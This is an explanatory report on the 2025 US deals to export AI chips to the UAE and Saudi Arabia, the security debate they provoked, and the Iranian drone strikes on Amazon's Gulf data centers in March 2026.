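# The security debate over American AI data centers in the Gulf after the 2026 strikes on Amazon

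## The May 2025 agreements to send American AI chips to the Gulf

In May 2025, on a tour of the Gulf, President Donald Trump announced deals that opened the way for American companies to sell large numbers of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and to run many of the data centers housing them. The biggest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing division.

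The agreements already had critics in Washington. Some feared diversion, in which controlled chips, or remote access to them, would pass to parties the United States wants to exclude, chiefly China. Others pointed to physical exposure, the risk that a data center's location leaves it, its power supply or its cables open to attack. How much either danger matters depends on what the governments agreed to, what officials only discussed with reporters, and how many chips had reached the Gulf when the war began.

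### Chips, clouds and gigawatts

Frontier compute usually means the large clusters of advanced chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models or run them at scale. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs. Its H100 was the common unit of comparison in 2025, although the more powerful Blackwell generation was replacing it. The Gulf deals mainly concern a Blackwell product called the GB300.

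Training builds a model from data. Thousands of chips, linked to work as one machine, run for weeks or months to produce the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Inference runs the finished model for users. A company can train a model thousands of miles from its customers and then copy the weights anywhere. Users wait for an answer during inference, so distance adds delay and they notice an outage at once.

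Most customers rent computing power instead of owning it. The companies that rent it out at global scale, called hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They group their data centers into cloud regions, each serving one part of the world, and divide each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with separate power and cooling, far enough from neighboring zones that a fire, a flood or a failed substation should not stop the whole region. A bank that keeps copies of its systems in two zones can keep operating if one fails. The design largely relies on zones failing one at a time.

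Engineers describe the size of an AI data center in megawatts or gigawatts because electricity limits its capacity. Operators replace chips every few years, but a site cannot run more of them than its power supply and cooling support. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Published estimates of how many GB300 chips a gigawatt can power differ by a factor of five. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated roughly 500,000 in a January 2026 memo, or 2 kilowatts for each chip with its share of cooling and networking. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an online law and policy journal, equates 35,000 chips with 100 megawatts, or nearly 3 kilowatts each. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study of the Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected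 only about 100,000 chips in the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. If those chips were the site's full load, each would use 10 kilowatts, far more than in the other two estimates, so the figure more likely describes a first installment. Two to three kilowatts a chip is a fair working figure for roughly checking many of the promises that follow.

### How Washington licensed chips for the Gulf

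A company that wants to export a controlled American product must ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, for a license to sell it to a particular buyer. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, with China as the target. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to other groups of countries. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, listed 22 countries, including all six Gulf monarchies, that came under the requirement in addition to those already under an American arms embargo. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a client note by the law firm Kelley Drye, attributed the extension to a heightened risk of diversion to China and used the UAE as its example.

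The 2023 rule let Washington decide on each sale, which meant it could delay a sale or attach conditions, but the rule was not a ban. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for places such as the Gulf, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went further and issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. Companies had until May 15 to comply. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how the rule divided countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import without limit. China and the other embargoed countries could expect refusal. Every other country, including the Gulf states, received a default allowance of 790 million units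 of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the allowance came to about 50,000 H100s per country. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could double it. BIS would presume approval up to the limit and refuse sales beyond it.

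Two exemptions made this cap much looser. An American hyperscaler could apply for approved status and then build in the Gulf outside the national allowance, provided it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and the allied countries, and at least half in the United States. A Gulf company could apply for a similar status covering particular sites, also outside the allowance. Large American data centers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would therefore have been possible under the Diffusion Rule, with hyperscalers limited mainly by the share of their chips they could place abroad. The BIS document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists reducing the risks from unchecked spread of the largest computing clusters as one of the rule's aims.

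The rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date and on the day Trump's tour began in Saudi Arabia, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) justifies the decision on the grounds that the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The agency also promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement.

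Neither had appeared by July 2026. The text was still in the regulations then, as the law firm Covington noted in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), but BIS was enforcing the older requirements instead. Kessler told Congress that month that the administration no longer intended to write a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

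For the Gulf, the rescission removed the cap but kept the license requirement. Until BIS loosened the rules for the UAE in July 2026, every large shipment of advanced chips to either country needed the Commerce Department's approval, though announcements of the deals often implied that the chips were already on their way.

### The UAE agreement

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The official terms come from three short American documents from that month, which mostly describe the site. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, which would make it the largest outside the United States. Nuclear, solar and gas plants will supply its power. G42, an Abu Dhabi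 AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is building the campus, and American companies are to operate the data centers. According to the release, the computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the two governments agreed to strengthen checks on customers' identities.

The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to Chavez, G42 supplies the land, money and buildings, while OpenAI and the other American firms supply and run the models and cloud software.

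The investment terms appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This commitment is part of an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. The third document, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It provides for easier entry for Emirati investment funds and a joint working group, to be set up within 30 days, to carry out the agreement and monitor progress.

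None of the three specifies a number of chips. The best-known term of the deal, 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters during the talks. A Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025) described a draft that would run from 2025 through at least 2027 and possibly to 2030. G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would take the rest for their own data centers in the UAE. The draft also had a stricter version of the investment promise, requiring G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. The sources warned that all of this could change and said the negotiators had left even the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group.

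Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported similar figures for Bloomberg in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. They calculated that G42 could buy computing power equal to between 1 million and 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. After the official announcements, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, noted that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention the reported quota. *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, from the business publication MEED, noted that the statements did not indicate the type of chip either.

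The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year is credible as a planning figure because it fits the size of the campus. Three years of deliveries would total 1.5 million chips, which would draw 3 to 4.5 gigawatts at 2 to 3 kilowatts each. But the quota remains a draft term, and no official American statement of May 2025 committed the United States to it.

The cost of the first phase is also poorly documented. Press accounts usually put Stargate UAE at $30 billion, while Chavez estimated about $14.4 billion. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 Blackwell chips, which Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) valued at roughly $1 billion. At that rate, the chips for a full gigawatt would cost between $10 billion and $14 billion, excluding buildings, power and cooling, so the $30 billion estimate looks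 closer to the cost of a finished site.

China was the reason for most of the security language, yet none of the three documents names it as the country to keep out. Much of the distancing from China had happened earlier. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an agreement, negotiated with input from both governments, that bound G42 to American export law and to checks designed to exclude Chinese customers. G42 also removed equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez classes the removal and the sales as voluntary corporate decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), the US government forced G42 to give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of Microsoft's investment. The two accounts may differ less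 than they seem to, since G42 wanted American chips and knew what Washington expected.

The Microsoft agreement covers only the computing that Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings. Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement as of October 2025, when Chavez found that the detailed security conditions and the means of enforcing them were still unresolved. He expected the eventual licenses to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require usage logs and American inspection rights.

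G42 has since begun piloting its own monitoring system. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as cryptographic tracking of every workload on a cluster, visible to American partners in real time. That page is promotional and does not establish that the tracking works. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system before Congress and called it voluntary.

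### The Saudi agreements

Saudi Arabia's arrangements were at first commercial. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched an AI company called Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. On the same visit, Trump announced a Saudi promise to invest $600 billion in the United States (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, 2025). Humain and Nvidia agreed on a first delivery of 18,000 GB300 chips to start a planned 500-megawatt cluster, and spoke of hundreds of thousands more over five years. AWS and Humain also announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", a group of data centers built for AI work. Amazon had already committed $5.3 billion to an ordinary cloud region in the kingdom, due to open in 2026, and Chavez treats the zone as an addition to it.

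Saudi Arabia and the United States did not yet have an AI framework like the UAE's. They signed one in November 2025, when the crown prince visited Washington and raised the Saudi investment promise to almost $1 trillion. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding on AI that "gives the Kingdom access to world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology from foreign influence. It does not give quantities or describe the safeguards.

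The chip quantities came from the companies. In a press release that week, HUMAIN (2025) announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years in data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States. It did not say how it would split them between the two countries. The release included a supportive quotation from Nvidia's chief executive, but the announcement was Humain's own. Later accounts nevertheless often treat the figure as a Saudi total and as a commitment by Nvidia. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, for instance, describes Nvidia as "supplying up to 600,000 GPUs" through the partnership.

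Under the same round of deals, AWS was to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in the Riyadh AI Zone. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was to develop a network of Saudi data centers with Humain, the largest of them over 500 megawatts. xAI would use the network to train future versions of its Grok models and run them for users. Jones (2025) reported in *MBS' visit heralds in tech deals*, for the news site Semafor, that the project would start with only 50 megawatts. Humain's release ties xAI to the 18,000 GB300s promised in May. At 50 megawatts, that is 2.8 kilowatts per chip, so those two figures at least seem to describe the same plan.

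Humain's longer-range target was 6.6 gigawatts, which it hoped would handle 7 percent of the world's AI work by 2030. Together with the Abu Dhabi campus, that exceeds the 8 to 10 gigawatts that CSIS gives as the combined target of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Such totals depend heavily on which announcements one believes.

### Why build in the Gulf

The administration's central argument was that if Washington refused to supply the Gulf states with chips, Huawei or another Chinese company would. This assumes that the Gulf states will build large data centers in any case. Supplying the chips would then keep the market for American firms and preserve some American say over how the machines are used. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote after meeting Sheikh Tahnoun that American companies had the best technology but were "no longer the only game in town", and that the country quickest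 to build a network of partners would win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the campus as a way of extending American technology to a strategic partner.

Much of the debate over the agreements depends on whether Chinese suppliers could have met the demand in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations put American chip designers "far ahead of their global competitors", which suggests that Gulf buyers had no equal alternative at the time. Chavez thought the gap was closing and that the chance to secure such partnerships might disappear as it did. On the day BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the main substitute for American hardware.

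Money was a second motive, and perhaps the main one for the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI were looking for wealthy backers for research and data centers. Gulf sovereign funds could invest very large sums, and under the matching clause in the UAE agreement, part of that money would go to American sites. Supporters could therefore answer the complaint that Washington was moving its AI industry overseas, as Brett McGurk, a former White House official for the Middle East, did in 2025. He was by then advising Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE.

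The Gulf also has abundant energy and governments that can approve a project quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations described this as a main attraction of the region, because developers in the United States face complicated permitting and a grid with limited room for new power. The measured advantage in speed was smaller than the rhetoric suggested. In a model used in Just Security's analysis, a data center of a modest 100 megawatts took an average of about 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. The gap may be wider for a site of several gigawatts, where an American developer has to find far more power in one place, but the model's published averages do not show whether it is.

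In its release, the Commerce Department also argued that nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for American companies to serve them without much delay. This is a reason to run models in the UAE, but not to train them there. The attraction of training in Abu Dhabi is cheap power and outside capital, and a company could in principle get the same result from a site in Texas or Norway. The announcements rarely distinguished between inference and training.

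### From announcement to delivery

On November 19, 2025, six months after the May announcements, the U.S. Department of Commerce issued the first approvals. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. The Middle East Institute's memo, which favors the deals, recommended publishing the requirements, on the grounds that chipmakers and builders could not plan around conditions they had not seen. It also called for a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because an AI chip loses much of its value when the next generation arrives.

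According to Just Security, the department had reportedly withheld its approval until it had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Concern elsewhere in the government about the UAE's ties to China further delayed approval. The agreement had made the chip exports possible, but officials could still use each license as a bargaining tool.

Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and Saudi government services have reportedly used them. G42 waited longer for its chips. On May 8, 2026, almost a year after the campus was unveiled and ten weeks after the war with Iran began, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered". He promised more but gave no number. The National reported his remarks in *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*. Just Security found that G42 had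 received only this first batch by the time the licensing rules changed in July. Some American chips were probably already in the UAE under a different arrangement, since Washington had approved exports to a Microsoft-operated facility there in September 2024.

The approved quantities were small compared with the plans. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 are about a third of its yearly supply under the reported draft. The same number approved for Humain is 6 percent of its three-year plan, although part of that plan is for the United States. Each approval would use roughly 100 megawatts, which is a tenth of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt and 2 percent of the whole campus. There is no public count of how many of the approved chips had arrived by May 2026.

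The buildings may be ready before the chips. According to early accounts, Stargate UAE would start up 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE Embassy's page, updated after the July rule, now gives 500 megawatts for the same year. A 200-megawatt stage would hold 70,000 to 100,000 GB300s, and the upper end matches the number Chavez gave for the first phase. A 500-megawatt stage would need at least 165,000, nearly five times what Commerce had approved for G42 in November 2025. The embassy's figure is the most recent, but it comes from a government with an interest in showing progress, and "coming online" can mean that a site has power and cooling while many of its racks are still empty.

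## What critics warned of before the war

Between May 2025 and February 2026, critics of the Gulf agreements warned that China might obtain the chips or rent time on them, that the United States would lose chips and data centers it needed at home, and that Gulf governments would gain leverage over American AI. Only a few critics, late in that period, warned that an enemy could attack the data centers.

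### Diversion to China

Worries about China dominated the first reactions, as the title of Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) suggests. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) had made the case in detail on May 8, days before Trump's tour, in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. They urged Washington not to approve unlimited sales. Both were fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

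The critics accepted that G42 had sold Chinese holdings and removed Huawei's equipment, but they doubted that this was enough. China was still the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the two countries' air forces had trained together in Xinjiang. The critics also found it revealing that Beijing, which usually objects when a country shuns Chinese technology, had not protested when G42 dropped Huawei. The trade and military ties are a firmer basis for concern than Beijing's silence, which is weak evidence because China may simply have preferred not to quarrel with a valuable partner.

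A Chinese customer could divert computing power without smuggling chips, by renting a cluster in Abu Dhabi over the internet and training a model there. Eight Senate Democrats (2025), led by Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, raised this possibility in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on May 19. They feared that the Chinese military would use Gulf computing to train models that could threaten American troops or the United States itself.

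Contracts and inspections can reduce this danger. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary by Carnegie fellows Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy published on May 16, 2025, lists the terms they would want. Buyers would cut their financial ties to China, remove Chinese equipment, report regularly where the chips were, and ask Washington before passing any on. Chinese customers would be barred from training advanced models remotely but could keep some ordinary cloud access, so that they stayed dependent on foreign suppliers. Washington could enforce these terms by withholding future licenses. AI chips need replacing every three to five years, so a buyer that broke the rules would risk losing its future supply.

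### Chips and data centers lost to the United States

The Schumer and Warren letter gave as much space to the supply of chips for American companies as to China. Nvidia had warned that its Blackwell chips were backlogged until the end of 2025, and the senators expected Gulf orders to push American startups further back in the queue. They argued that over the longer term, companies would build data centers wherever a government offered the most money. They also accused Trump of personal gain, citing Saudi and Emirati purchases of his family's cryptocurrencies.

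The senators wrote of "millions" of chips, a figure from press reports and company plans, not from any official American commitment. This objection depends heavily on volume. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years carried a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep frontier development in the United States. They became concerned at about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years for Saudi or Emirati companies, which would put those companies on course for frontier-scale data centers. With more than a million by 2027, a single company could build the largest training cluster in the world.

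The draft UAE deal was above that line, and the licenses that followed were below it. Under the draft, G42 would reportedly have received 100,000 chips a year, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years at the paper's rate of 2.5 H100s for each GB200, the predecessor of the GB300. At the same rate, the 35,000 GB300s that Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025 equal roughly 90,000 H100s. The objection was therefore strong against the draft deal but much weaker against what Washington had licensed by the time the war began.

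On July 31, 2025, Warren wrote to the same two secretaries again, this time with Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. Warren and Rounds (2025) wanted the promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to keep that rule's incentives for companies to hold most of their training capacity in the United States. They compared AI with semiconductor manufacturing, where the American share of world production had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. The letter shows that concern about offshoring crossed party lines, but it names no Gulf country, and its complaint about "generous subsidies" could apply to any host.

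American ownership helps prevent diversion but does not solve this problem. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that if Washington let American companies build freely in the Gulf, every developer would feel pressure to follow its rivals toward cheap energy and capital. They thought the energy shortage at home was largely a matter of permits, and that companies could otherwise turn to Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. In June they added, in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, that companies with room to expand in Abu Dhabi would lobby less for faster permits in the United States.

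### Leverage for Gulf governments

A country that hosts much of America's computing gains bargaining power. In *Lawmakers Raise Alarm Over Trump's Middle East AI Giveaway*, a joint statement published by Senator Jack Reed's office the week of the deals, seven Democrats from both houses of Congress warned that the United States could come to rely on the Middle East for AI, as it relied on Taiwan for advanced chips and had once relied on the Gulf for oil. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* warned that the Saudis and Emiratis would gain "immense long-term leverage" if American companies came to depend on Gulf energy for training because the United States had failed to expand its own supply.

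Before delivery, Washington controls chips that the Gulf states want. Once the chips are on Emirati or Saudi soil, a dissatisfied host could freeze its payments, return to Chinese suppliers or, in the extreme case, seize the machines, according to Just Security. Washington could still refuse new licenses, but that would take years to have an effect, while a seizure could take a day.

Some prewar criticism that sounds like a warning of war was about the Gulf states' allegiance. In *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (November 2025), Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, questioned the wisdom of placing critical digital infrastructure "on a geopolitical fault line". He had just argued that no amount of American investment or technology would make the Gulf states turn away from China, so he meant the fault line between Washington and Beijing. ChinaTalk's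 *About That AI Middle East Deal* likewise objected that the Gulf states were not reliable American allies and should not hold a large share of the world's computing power.

### The replies of 2025

The administration answered mainly by pointing to competition with China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called the deals a "game-changer in the global AI race" in a post that KVIA quoted, and said they would help make American technology the global standard before competitors caught up. Lutnick had described the Abu Dhabi campus in similar terms. The Commerce and State Departments said there would be security safeguards and the United States would have to approve the data centers' operators, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*.

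Nvidia replied to the senators that the deals would bring growth and tax revenue and help build AI infrastructure in the United States. On security, it said that Middle Eastern data centers "will be built securely on American technology", according to The Media Line. The company did not explain what would make them secure. American technology may help keep Chinese suppliers out, but it does not protect the buildings from air attack.

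Outside government, the Middle East Institute also argued that China would fill any gap the United States left. The figures available at the time gave little support to that argument in the short term. Just Security cited public estimates that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, would produce about 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2025. The draft UAE deal covered 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, each more powerful than an Ascend chip. Chinese buyers also wanted more Ascend chips than SMIC could make. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. Even if the estimates were too low, China could not have matched the American offer in 2025. It was less clear whether it could do so by 2030, which mattered because the campus would take years to build.

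All of these replies dealt with China, jobs or market share. In May 2025 critics had not asked about attacks on the data centers, so Nvidia and the departments were not being evasive by leaving them out.

### The argument from drones

Around July 22, 2025, the Washington Post published *The gulf is not the place to build the world's AI infrastructure*, an opinion article by Sam Winter-Levy, the Carnegie fellow who had written in May about China and offshoring, and his colleague Christopher Chivvis. According to its subtitle, drone threats made the UAE and Saudi Arabia "the wrong homes for critical AI data centers". A month before the article appeared, near the end of a twelve-day war with Israel, Iran had fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar.

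Winter-Levy (2025) summarized the case in a Bluesky post, writing that the administration's plan would put a key part of the world's AI infrastructure in places "highly vulnerable to drone attack", but that physical security had "barely registered in the public debate". Inspections and American operators might address the other objections, but they would not remedy this one because the problem was the location.

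Mona Yacoubian, who directs the Middle East program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and Samuel Zabin, an intern there, wrote *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* in early 2026, shortly before the fighting began, and described conflict as looming. They argued that Iran and its allies had attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in earlier conflicts because economies and armies depended on them. If computing became as important, the same attackers would have reason to strike data centers, the power plants that feed them and the undersea cables that connect them.

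Winter-Levy and Chivvis concluded that critical data centers belonged outside the Gulf. But Yacoubian and Zabin expected the region to remain central to AI with or without the United States, and saw real benefits in American involvement, including a wider reach for American technology in Africa and Asia. They wanted Washington to make protecting computing a new security priority in a region that its official strategy was playing down. Attack was only one of their concerns, alongside diversion to China, the loss of American influence over AI standards, and surveillance by Gulf governments.

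### Oil plants, cables and data centers

Yacoubian and Zabin relied on two precedents. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two oil processing facilities belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and stopped nearly half of the kingdom's production. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed responsibility. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Many accused the Houthis, who denied it. Ships' anchors also cut cables in those waters, so the damage is better evidence that the route is fragile than that anyone cut the cables on purpose.

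The Aramco comparison fits best on concentration. An AI campus of 10 square miles is as fixed and as easy to find as an oil plant, and an attacker could shut all of it down by striking its power supply, without damaging a single server. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, an essay from the first days of the war, pointed out that backup generators can keep a data center running for only hours and that a 5-gigawatt site cannot run on diesel.

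In scale, the comparison with oil fit what Gulf computing might become better than what it was when the war began. Saudi oil mattered to the entire world in 2019, whereas the Gulf held very little frontier compute at the start of the war. Commerce had approved a total of about 175,000 H100-equivalents for G42 and Humain combined, most of them probably still undelivered. A single xAI site in Tennessee already had around 200,000 H100s in May 2025. Yacoubian and Zabin themselves noted that computing has no single point of capture because it depends on chips, software and energy as well as buildings. They therefore considered its vulnerability "far more limited and conditional" than that of oil.

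Data centers also recover differently from oil facilities. Aramco restored its output within weeks, which Marks attributes to spare capacity, operational depth and strategic reserves. Operators cannot stockpile computing as Aramco stores oil, but they can move the work elsewhere if copies of the software and data exist there. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, considered copies in other regions the cheapest protection, although many customers keep theirs in one region to save on transfer costs. A bank's records need little capacity at a new site, but a large AI model needs thousands of free chips, and a training run needs another cluster of similar size, even if it restarts from saved weights. If chips were as scarce as the senators claimed in 2025, few such clusters would be idle.

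A damaged data center building is harder to restore than an oil plant with spare equipment, so the Aramco precedent was too optimistic a guide to rebuilding. The World Economic Forum (2026) cited an average American development cost of $11.7 million per megawatt, or about $1.2 billion for a 100-megawatt site. It attributed slow recovery to construction times, scarce parts and the difficulty of restarting power and cooling. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's damaged sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in September 2026.

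Cables matter mostly for inference, because a training run can continue on the links inside the building if a cable is cut. Users in Abu Dhabi could still reach a data center there, but the cut would affect customers abroad, whom the Commerce Department had wanted the campus to serve. Marks noted that the Gulf's cables run through the Strait of Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandab, at the mouth of the Red Sea, so a regional war could threaten both routes at once.

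### How much physical exposure counted

The documents support Winter-Levy's claim that his subject was neglected, though he had an interest in making it. Neither the May letter from the Senate Democrats nor the July letter from Warren and Rounds mentions an air attack or any other physical attack on a data center. Warren and Rounds did ask for "robust security requirements on overseas facilities", about nine days after the Post article appeared, but the danger they described was the misuse of exported technology. The joint statement is perhaps the strongest evidence, because its signatories included the senior Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee and on both intelligence committees, who were well placed to consider the threat from Iranian drones. The vulnerability they described was reliance on a foreign supplier.

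Winter-Levy's own earlier work has the same gap. His two May 2025 articles with Phillips-Robins do not discuss an attack on the data centers, and their June article for Just Security mentions regional instability only as a possible strain on Gulf budgets.

Official policy had a similar emphasis, at least in public. Scroll.in reported that Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains that the UAE and Qatar had joined by early 2026, contained nothing about defending the data centers. In the same article, written after the war had begun, Zabin told the news site Rest of World that the US government and the industry had put expansion ahead of protection against attack. Officials may have discussed the danger privately, and the security conditions that Commerce attached to its November approvals remain unpublished. But the risk of physical attack received little attention in the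 public debate, though it was clearly raised in July 2025 and again just before the war.

Iranian drone strikes could therefore confirm only some of the critics' warnings. A successful strike is direct evidence that Gulf data centers are within an enemy's reach, as Winter-Levy and Chivvis had argued, but not that a Chinese company rented time on a G42 cluster or that Humain's order delayed a startup in California. Strikes are more relevant to the warning about offshoring, because they harm the United States more when a larger share of American computing is in the Gulf. That share was still small just before the war.

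## The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war began on February 28, 2026, with joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Washington called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. Within hours Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states, several of which host American bases. A two-week ceasefire began on April 8. Talks in Pakistan that month produced no peace deal, and Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely while keeping an American blockade in place, according to ABC News' *Tehran says overnight US strikes render ceasefire 'meaningless'* (2026).

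The ceasefire held only in part. The United States and Iran traded strikes around June 10. A week later Trump signed an initial agreement that required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Kuwait and Bahrain reported new Iranian attacks on June 28, and the same day an American official said both sides had agreed to stop, as ABC News' *US and Iran agree to stop strikes* (2026) reported. By July 9 they were fighting again, according to CBS News' *Iran says 14 killed in U.S. strikes as war ramps back up*.

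The ceasefire gave way to renewed fighting in July, but diplomacy continued, and by July 10 mediators were working to save the talks. By October 22, the United States was withdrawing some of its forces, according to CBS News' *U.S. reduces troop footprint in Mideast as indirect talks with Iran continue*. The worst of the fighting appeared to be over by then, but the United States and Iran had not reached a final settlement.

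### Three sites in about seventeen hours

AWS had cloud regions in two of the Gulf states under attack, the UAE and Bahrain. Its public status page is the most precise record of what happened to those regions, because every notice is time-stamped.

AWS posted its first notice at 12:51 UTC on March 1, late afternoon in the UAE. It soon traced the problem to a loss of power in one of the UAE region's three availability zones. Almost five hours after the first notice, it added that "objects" had struck the data center, "creating sparks and fire". Firefighters had cut the power to the building and its generators, and AWS was waiting for permission to turn it back on. Its notices give both 12:00 and 12:30 UTC as the start of the problem. Snowflake's *AWS - Middle East (UAE)* (2026), an incident report by a data company that runs on AWS, gives 12:25, which supports the later time.

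Two more sites failed the next morning, March 2. AWS reported trouble in one Bahrain zone at 05:56 UTC and in a second UAE zone three minutes later. The failures may have begun earlier, since Confluent, a company that runs on AWS, recorded a start time of about 05:00 in *Elevated error rates in AWS me-south-1 and me-central-1 regions* (2026).

These times explain most of the disagreement over dates. At 05:56 UTC it was Monday, March 2, in the Gulf but still Sunday evening in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* accordingly dates all three strikes to Sunday, March 1. The usual phrase "the March 1 strikes" is correct in Pacific time, but in the Gulf the damage occurred over two days.

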